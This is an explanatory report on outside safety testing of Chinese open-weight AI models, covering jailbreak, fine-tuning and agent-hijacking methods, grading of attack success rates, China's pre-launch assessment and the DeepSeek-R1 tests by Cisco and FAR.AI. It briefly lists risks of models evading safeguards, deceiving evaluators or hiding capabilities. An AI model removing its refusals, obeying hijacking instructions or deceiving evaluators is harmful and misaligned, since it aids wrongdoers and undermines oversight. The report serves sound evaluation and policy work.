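# Independent safety tests of Chinese open-weight AI models after release

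## Open weights, safeguards and how outsiders test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own machines. Since January 2025, Chinese developers have published several of the most capable open-weight models, and government institutes, security firms, non-profits and university groups have tested them after release. The testers try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, record which topics it won't discuss, and measure how much it helps with weapons and hacking. Before a generative AI service opens to the public in China, its provider must complete a registration, known as the filing, which includes a security assessment. The outside tests give some idea of what that assessment catches and what it lets through.

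Most of the tests cover three model families. DeepSeek releases a small number of very large models under its own name. Alibaba, the Hangzhou e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, which includes more than 460 models, many small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Moonshot AI makes Kimi and, like DeepSeek, is known for large models that need a server.

Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models have all been downloaded widely, though the counts are rough. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing model files, reported that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 942.1 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026 and 128.2 million of DeepSeek's by January. A single Kimi model, K2.5, had reached 11.7 million by late May. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a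 later notice from China's trade-promotion council, cites about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads from Hugging Face during 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion. In the notice, that number is a running total across all platforms, but Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives it as the total for six months.

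Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers access hundreds of hosted models, gives a different ranking. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places there by weekly use in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The five included DeepSeek but not Qwen.

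### Two places for a safeguard

A model-level safeguard is refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the weights, so every download includes it. A system-level safeguard is a filter, classifier or monitor that the host of a service runs around the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses both terms. Z.ai is the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards agency NIST.

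Suppose someone asks a well-guarded hosted app for a program that locks a company's files and demands a ransom. A classifier checks the request first and can block it before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model answers under the host's standing instructions, and its training should lead it to refuse. If the user finds a wording that gets round the refusal, another classifier can check the answer and block it. The host also keeps a log and can close the account. Once it notices a pattern, it can change the filter or the model for every user at once.

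On a downloaded copy, the same message goes straight to the model. No classifier screens it unless the user installs one, nobody keeps a log, and the user writes the standing instructions. If the model refuses, the user can ask again repeatedly, write the beginning of the model's answer, or alter the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. They also note that a released model cannot be recalled. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because other people have copies on their own machines.

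Researchers are trying to make model-level safeguards harder to remove. Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard take an amount of work closer to retraining the model than to a few steps of further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this and weight encryption among the promising methods, but reports that nobody has yet demonstrated the encryption schemes on a frontier-size model. For now, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards "much easier to remove" on open-weight models, but adds that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do it.

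Besides using the developer's app or running a private copy, people can use an open-weight model through a cloud company that hosts it and decides which filters to add. A test of "DeepSeek" may therefore concern the developer's service, another company's service or the bare weights. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. It tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models with none added, as a self-hosting user would get them. This is a fair comparison of what each user gets, but it cannot show whose refusal training is better, because the filters also affect the American scores.

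### From harmful request to success rate

A safeguard test starts with a list of harmful requests. Academic studies often use public collections such as AdvBench, which developers can train against. CAISI avoided that problem by writing 30 private requests about hacking, but outsiders cannot check whether those requests were reasonable. Each had a plainly malicious purpose, because much of what attackers do with computers is also routine work for defenders. Short lists also give imprecise results. With 30 requests, one answer changes the measured rate by 3.3 percentage points, and at a true rate of 50% the standard error is about 9 points.

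The tester then chooses an attack, or none. These are the main classes:

| Class | What the attacker does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Puts the harmful request plainly, with no attempt to get round the safeguards; testers use it as the baseline | Hosted services and downloads |
| Jailbreak | Shapes the input so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse | Hosted services and downloads |
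| Multi-turn attack | Spreads a jailbreak over several messages of one conversation | Hosted services and downloads |
| Prefill attack | Writes the opening of the model's own answer | Downloads, and hosted services that allow it |
| Agent hijacking | Hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, to turn it from its user's task | Hosted services and downloads |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples that undo its refusals | Downloads, and hosted services that offer fine-tuning |
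| Abliteration | Edits the weights so that the model stops refusing | Downloads only |

Test results depend partly on how many times the tester tries each request. Most models pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, ninety tries give a chance of about 60%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. By one of their grading methods, half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Anyone with a downloaded copy can repeat a request at no cost but electricity, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing.

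A person or a second model then grades the answers, and the attack success rate is the share of requests on which the attack worked. Each tester decides what counts as success. In a hypothetical test of twenty harmful requests using one jailbreak, three testers could grade the same answers by different standards. One might count anything other than a refusal, another only answers that carry out the whole request, and the third answers with details that a wrongdoer could use.

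| What the model does | Answers | Any answer | Full compliance | Useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies beside the point | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Does part of the task, vaguely | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Does part of the task, with usable specifics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does the whole task, vaguely | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Does the whole task, with usable specifics | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
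| Attack success rate | 20 | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The model behaved the same way in all three columns. The last rule counts a partial answer that full compliance leaves out, so it is not simply a stricter form of full compliance.

In practice, the gap between graders can be far larger. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models, one of them Qwen3-8B, and graded the results in three ways. One attack puts the request in a language that is rare in training data. A grader that only checks for stock refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A grading model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%, the lowest. On Qwen3-8B alone, the two figures were 96% and 0%. The team read 50 final answers from one of the other models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The study covers only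 50 requests per model, but a gap of 93 points is hard to put down to chance. Without human labels for each answer, Nguyen and colleagues cannot say how often each grader was wrong.

CAISI reports two grades side by side because a model may comply with a jailbreak and still produce nothing useful. The first is the share of answers that a grading model marks "fully compliant", and the second is how many details from a question's checklist appear in the answer. Neither grade measures accuracy, as CAISI states for its biology test, so a confident wrong answer can score as high as a correct one.

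All this makes it risky to compare rates from different reports. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the test must measure that quantity accurately. They give the parallel of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, which would be invalid. A rate from one try per request and a rate from the best of many tries differ in the same way. On one model in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rephrases the request led an attack based on nested fiction by 32 points. After a change in how many tries and search paths each attack was allowed, the rephrasing attack trailed by 50 points.

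CAISI runs 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reports the result of the most effective one, because a real attacker would use whichever worked best. But if the tester picks and scores the best jailbreak on the same requests, part of its score comes from luck. For its agent tests, CAISI chose the attacks beforehand on a separate set of cases, but it describes no such split for the jailbreaks. The safest comparisons are between models tested in the same study with the same requests, number of tries and grader.

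### Four properties under one word

Press coverage and some test reports call a model "unsafe" based on quite different findings. For example, the model may answer harmful requests made directly, which suggests gaps in its refusal training, or a jailbreak may get past its refusals. Many models do well on direct requests but badly against jailbreaks.

Dangerous capability, which is separate from refusal, is how much a model could help with a weapon or a break-in if it had no safeguards. Testers measure it with as many safeguards as possible removed, and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests. A weak model that answers everything may do little harm. Reliable refusals give less protection in a capable open-weight model than in a hosted service, because a determined user can remove them and keep most of the model's capability. CAISI therefore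 treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Agent security tests cover hijacking, in which a third party turns the model against its user, rather than jailbreaking, in which the user is the wrongdoer. CAISI's test gives the model tasks in a simulated office, hides hostile instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and checks whether the model carries them out. The result is again an attack success rate, but it does not show whether the same model would explain how to make a poison.

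### Who tests, and why

Outsiders test these models partly because the developers publish little. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public information that leading open-weight developers run rigorous safety evaluations, and a year later CAISI noted that Z.ai had released no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards. Open weights also make testing easier, because testers need no permission and the developer cannot change their copy of the model partway through.

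Every group of testers has something at stake. CAISI and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, work for governments concerned about weapons and cyberattacks. National rivalry is also a factor for CAISI, whose reports measure the gap between Chinese and American models. Its results have drawn criticism in the United States. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that several of its scores for a DeepSeek model agreed with the developer's own but that its figures on one programming benchmark were off by a wide margin. This criticism concerned capability scores, not safeguards. Readers can check only what a tester publishes, and CAISI keeps the requests it uses to test safeguards private.

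Security firms sell filters, monitoring and testing services, and a high failure rate for a famous model is good advertising for all three. The figure may still be right, but it is worth checking how many requests were tested and what counted as a success. Non-profits don't sell these products, but many exist because their founders and donors fear severe misuse of AI, and an alarming result supports their concern. Academics gain most from a new attack with a high success rate, which gives them a reason to grade generously. These groups overlap. The paper by Casper and colleagues has authors from universities, non-profits, Hugging Face and UK AISI, and Chouldechova and her co-authors all work at Microsoft, which also sells AI services.

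Chinese universities, laboratories and companies also test Chinese models. They work under the same government that runs the filing, which may make some findings awkward to publish, especially those on political refusals. But when they report a serious weakness involving jailbreaks or weapons, national rivalry cannot explain the result, because they have a stake in the reputation of Chinese models abroad.

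## What the Chinese pre-launch assessment tests

Providers submit the filing, with its security assessment, to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the regulator and six other government bodies issued in July 2023, require the filing. The assessment mostly tests whether a model's answers contain banned, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. It has no pass mark for resisting jailbreaks or for refusing to help with weapons or hacking.

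### Who has to file

Article 17 of the Measures covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could shape opinion or bring people together to act. The Measures don't define the phrase further, but a chatbot open to anyone is the obvious case. Under Article 22, a company that sells other programs access to its model through an API is a provider, just as a company with its own app is. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a bank whose staff use a model internally has nothing to file.

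The Measures don't mention open weights. Read literally, they require no filing from a developer that only uploads weights, because weights generate no text until somebody runs them. Article 2 supports this reading, since it exempts development that doesn't include offering a service to the public. A regulator could still argue that a free download offers the technology to the public, and no article rules that out.

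DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run public chat services in China, so they have to file anyway. But the Measures don't require a developer to complete the filing before it publishes weights, and they don't cover people who use a download abroad. The penalties also apply to the service. Where other laws set no penalty, Article 21 lets the authorities warn or criticise a provider and order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, but downloaded copies of the model would still work.

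### Thirty-one risks and three banks of questions

The Measures leave the content of the assessment to technical documents. The older one is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, in force since 1 November 2025, is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 under the older document, and the models of 2026 came out under the newer one. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

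TC260-003 gave developers an indirect reason to file an open-weight model, because it required providers that built a service on another company's foundation model to choose one already on file with the regulator. The 2025 standard no longer contains that clause.

Both texts list the same 31 risks in five categories. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of test questions for each risk.

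| Category | Risks | What it covers | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power; harm to national security or the national image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; other banned content | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 50 |
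| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in services such as medical information | 20 |

Each provider builds its own question banks and should update them at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and an answer fails if it contains any of those risks. A separate bank has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two categories.

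Another bank also has at least 500 questions, which the model must not refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A provider therefore can't pass by training its model to refuse every question about politics. But the test only measures whether the model replies, so reciting the official account of an event counts the same as discussing it freely.

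Only some of these numbers are requirements. In TC260-003, the sample sizes and pass marks are requirements, but most of the question bank sizes are recommendations, which cannot change the overall verdict. In the 2025 standard, the main text requires at least 90% of the model's answers to be free of the 31 risks. It also requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The question bank sizes, the sampling and the pass marks for refusals appear only in an appendix marked "for reference".

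The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output. Both texts define model-generated content as what comes directly from the model, without further processing, so a filter on the answers should not help a developer reach 90%. This favours training safeguards into the model itself, which fits with the political refusals that researchers later found in the weights. However, neither text requires the tester to switch off filters on incoming questions.

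The rest of the assessment covers data and paperwork. For example, people check at least 4,000 items of training data, and 96% of those items must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. The assessor also looks for complaint channels and copyright rules.

### An imaginary model at the pass marks

For the main test under the 2025 standard, a provider must draw two samples of at least 1,000 questions each. People judge the answers to one sample, and software judges the answers to the other using keywords or a classifier. TC260-003 required a third sample because it treated keywords and classifiers separately. For the refusal tests, the provider must draw at least 300 questions from each bank.

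| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Wrong answers allowed | The imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 100 | 70 wrong: pass |
| Clean answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 100 | 85 wrong: pass |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 | 12 answered: pass |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 | 18 refused: fail |

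This model fails only because it refuses too many harmless questions. It would pass if its provider retrained it to refuse three fewer, even if it still answered the 12 questions it should refuse. Neither text limits how often a provider may try again.

The pass marks apply to the whole sample, not to individual risks. If the main bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 25 of those. A model could get all 25 wrong and still pass with up to 75 other errors. If the refusal bank has 500 questions, including the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 contains about 12 of those. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still pass, with a refusal rate of 96%.

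A sample of 1,000 questions is much larger than CAISI's set of 30 hacking requests, so chance has little effect on the result. A model that gets 12% of the questions wrong would pass only about 3% of the time. Because the questions are meant to provoke problematic answers, a 10% error rate doesn't mean that 10% of a model's everyday answers are unlawful.

A bigger gap is that neither text requires testers to ask a question more than once. A model with a 5% chance of answering each question it should refuse would on average score 95%, which is the pass mark. But someone who asked it one of those questions 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the tries were independent.

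Under TC260-003, a provider that fails an item must explain why and describe how it plans to meet the requirement. The overall verdict is then that the service partially meets the requirements. The document does not specify which verdicts are good enough for the filing.

### Jailbreaks, weapons, hacking and agents

Neither text requires anyone to try a jailbreak, so the assessment produces no attack success rate. The 2025 standard does require providers to monitor user input for malicious attacks, including injection attacks, which hide instructions in the input. The assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents and logs. A provider may include jailbreaks in its own question banks, but the rules for those banks specify topics and numbers of questions, not methods of attack.

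The 31 risks do not include CBRN weapons. A question about making a bomb could come under terrorism, violence or danger to another person's health, so some providers probably include a few. Such questions would test whether the model refuses a direct request, not whether it has dangerous capabilities.

The general provisions of TC260-003 instruct providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage is in Chapter 4, and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

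The assessment also can't detect agent hijacking or measure how well a model breaks into computers, because no test gives the model tools or files. Both texts treat generative AI as a service that produces text, images, audio or video, and each test consists of a question and an answer.

The 2025 standard comes closest to addressing open weights in its section on models that run on the user's own device. The provider must require users to activate the service through official channels, build in a keyword filter, keep logs and send security updates whenever the device is online. These duties make sense for a phone maker that remains connected to its customers' phones, but they do little for a model that someone has downloaded from Hugging Face and runs on a private server, because no provider manages that copy.

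After an important update, the provider must assess the model again in-house. Neither text defines "important", so developers, who release new versions every few months, can largely decide which ones need a new assessment.

### Who runs the assessment

TC260-003 lets the provider do the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the safety assessment and the manager in charge of the legal part must all sign the report. A provider that assesses itself writes the questions and grades the answers, so two companies that both report 95% may have used very different tests.

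Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. Both standards also serve as a reference for the regulator, and the 2025 text lists testing and evaluation among its uses. Officials can therefore run their own tests, but none of the three texts requires them to do so before a launch or describes what such a test would contain.

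Some state-linked testing happens outside the filing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter. A later issue, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, attributes the benchmark's regular updates partly to CAICT's work with an industry alliance that gets developers to take part. The filing texts do not require developers to participate in these evaluations.

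The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to UK AISI and similar institutes. It is a network of existing institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) reports that the association did not appear set up to test frontier models independently, though this may have changed since.

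### Binding rules and guidance

The Interim Measures are binding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also classes China's rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents as binding, and contrasts them with voluntary technical standards. GB/T 45654-2025 is formally voluntary, since its catalogue entry lists it as a "recommended" national standard, but a provider would find it hard to ignore because it exists to support the compulsory filing. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

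The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, covers much of what the filing tests omit. TC260 prepared the version of 14 September 2026 under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The Framework's list of risks includes models that obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators or hide their capabilities. It also includes agents with access to networks, programs and files, where poor monitoring or isolation could lead to real actions beyond the intended limits.

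None of this requires a developer to test for such behaviour. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, found that the Framework sets no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. A Reuters article in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, also reports the firm's view that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. If that is right, a developer can meet its legal duties without measuring whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

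### What the developers publish

The assessment report goes to the regulator, and neither standard requires the provider to publish it. SemiAnalysis tried to find out how much reaches the public by other routes. In a report covered in October 2026, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It counted 741 as product models and 116 as research models. Its researchers went through each model's model cards, release notes and technical reports.

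A safety result counted only if it was for a named model and gave a number or a substantive finding. It could cover harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count. By this standard, 31 releases (3.6%) had a published result, and only 9 (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

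These figures cover only what the companies have disclosed. The companies may have tested far more in private, and the filing requires some private testing of any model behind a public service. Arab48 points to a public document in which DeepSeek describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but such a description gives outsiders nothing to check against a particular release.

SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to that model's other sizes and versions, so a developer that publishes many small variants gets a lower percentage than one that publishes a few large models. The firm warns against using the percentages to rank the companies. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

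SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model together with public tests of dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding depends less on how one counts. The lack of public tests at launch matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because results published after launch come too late to stop people from downloading the model.

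Incidents are also hard to track. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, notes that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no general public disclosure requirement either. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had identified, but it took the list down, and its website now refers readers to state databases for future findings.

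### The export controls of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that addresses open weights through export controls. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Exporters of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson, in English, giving the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems as a reason.

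The draft would also restrict the weights and other core technology of the largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three alternative thresholds:

- at least 10^26 operations of training computation, about five times the estimate for the largest Chinese models so far;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached by October, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max;
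- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restriction would apply to models trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines by the harm a leak could do to national security, the economy or public safety.

Under the Interim Measures, a public app or API in mainland China triggers the filing, but uploading weights alone probably doesn't. The export draft would require a licence to transfer restricted weights abroad, but would leave API access, apps and web services for foreign customers uncontrolled. However, the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, which developers could publish as soon as they registered them, and it exempted technology already in the public domain. The draft would therefore give the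 government a record of what leaves the country, and perhaps a way to stop it later, without delaying most open-weight releases.

While the draft was out for comment, a temporary registration duty applied to all 40 technologies. A week later, media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won approval for global use of their models, citing Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), the two companies had completed "the registration process" and the procedures for open-sourcing and for authorising use abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*.

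DeepSeek and MiniMax completed an export formality. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the form requires the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. None of these is a safety result. Exame also notes that the post about the registration named no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents, and that a Chinese registration does not bind other governments. The news is therefore no evidence that officials tested either company's models for jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities.

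The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Bloomberg's Luz Ding and Mark Anderson still described the rules as a draft, but they found that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released recent models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot did this by removing cyber-related data from training. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The draft is probably not the only cause. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. In early November, an official at China's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers and wanted security measures built in during development.

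## DeepSeek-R1: the first tests after release and the developer's own figures

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Within about two weeks, Cisco and the non-profit FAR.AI had published tests of its safeguards. Researchers at the state-owned telecom operator China Unicom published theirs later in February. DeepSeek gave its own figures in a *Nature* paper in September.

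These scores don't reflect the models DeepSeek offers today. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, CAISI tested that update later the same year, and newer models have since replaced both R1 and the American models it was compared with. R1 is still worth examining closely because both outsiders and DeepSeek tested it, and DeepSeek published results with its filter on and off.

### Cisco's 50 requests

Cisco, the American network equipment company, published the best-known result on 31 January 2025. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, worked with a group at the University of Pennsylvania and reported an attack success rate of 100%.

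The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists HarmBench's seven categories, which range from chemical weapons and cybercrime to harassment and copyright violations. An algorithm searched for a working jailbreak for each request. The team set R1's temperature to 0 so that the model would pick its most likely words and others could reproduce the result. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

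Cisco did not publish the algorithm, the number of attempts per request or the detailed grading rules. It counted an attack as successful when R1 gave an "affirmative answer", so the 100% success rate doesn't measure how many answers would have helped a criminal. Cisco sells a product that tests and protects AI systems, and it recommends third-party filters in its write-up.

The team ran the same test on five American models. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with an attack success rate of 26%, according to Dyos (2025) in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. SecurityWeek puts the other four between 36% and 96%. Meta's Llama 3.1 had the 96% rate, Futurism reports. GPT-4o had 86% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 64%, which leaves 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dyos also reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

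*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reversed the GPT-4o and Gemini figures, presenting them as the shares of harmful prompts that the models blocked rather than the shares that succeeded. If GPT-4o had blocked 86%, attacks on it would have succeeded only 14% of the time, well outside SecurityWeek's range. The error made the American models look much safer than they were, and the article went on to recommend banning DeepSeek in the United States.

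### What 50 out of 50 supports

The table adds the exact two-sided 95% interval for each rate, which allows for the luck of drawing these 50 requests and not others.

| Model | Weights | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 48 | 96% | 86.3–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 43 | 86% | 73.3–94.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 32 | 64% | 49.2–77.1% |
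| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 18 | 36% | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 13 | 26% | 14.6–40.3% |

If attacks succeed at a true rate *p*, the chance of 50 successes in a row is *p*^50. The lower end of the interval for R1 is the rate at which that chance is 2.5%, or 0.025^(1/50), about 93%. So the test doesn't prove that R1 never resists, because a model that resisted one request in 20 would still fail all 50 about 8% of the time.

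The interval also applies only to HarmBench requests made using this attack. It doesn't cover other lists of requests, other languages, less skilled attackers or direct requests.

R1 and Llama differ by two requests, a gap that chance could easily produce. Llama is an American open-weight model, so the test gives little reason to attribute R1's weakness to its Chinese origin. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance, but o1-preview was a hosted service, so OpenAI's filters may account for part of it.

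Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, may have damaged the model's safeguards. Its test could not show this because it did not compare R1 with the same model trained another way. DeepSeek later published figures that come closer to such a comparison.

Cisco's researchers have since become more cautious about relying on a single figure. Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models in *Proprietary Problems* and found that single-turn and multi-turn attacks ranked them differently. They concluded that a single-turn success rate may not be enough to base safety decisions on.

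### Fine-tuning away the refusals

Cisco changed only the input to the model. In *Illusory Safety*, published by FAR.AI on 3 February, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could remove a model's refusals by training it further. They compared a model related to R1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune.

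The tested model was R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a relative of R1 that DeepSeek made by further training a Llama model from Meta on 800,000 examples generated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in its freely available version, states that the distilled models did not go through reinforcement learning, the stage in which R1 was rewarded for safe answers. The distilled model's refusals may therefore come partly from Meta's training, and the result doesn't automatically apply to the full R1.

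The attack combined adversarial fine-tuning with a jailbreak. The team graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grading model. The grading model checks whether the tested model refused and, if not, how specific and convincing its answer was. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data, but the team got harmful examples past both. Google did not block such examples before training.

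Murphy and colleagues concluded that the weakness affects any model that users can fine-tune, whoever made it. They judged that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models. A host can also withdraw its fine-tuning service, but neither measure works on a downloaded copy of a model.

One version of the distilled model scored 93%, higher than the result the team chose to report, but its answers had become much worse and it no longer reasoned. Because a high score did not rule out poor answers, the team read through answers from the reported version and found that they were typically detailed.

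The full R1 was tested only in a second experiment, which used about a dozen known jailbreaks and no fine-tuning. Most of the jailbreaks made the models' answers more harmful, but by less than fine-tuning did. R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the other models, with a particularly large gap on non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking. The models' ranking changed from one jailbreak to the next.

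FAR.AI's verdict was milder than Cisco's, published three days earlier. The methods probably explain much of the difference, since Cisco's algorithm searched for a jailbreak that worked on each request, whereas FAR.AI mostly used fixed ones and scored the quality of the answers. FAR.AI also used one automated attack that rewrites requests. It sometimes made a harmful request nearly harmless, and the grading model still gave the answer a high score.

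### A test in Chinese

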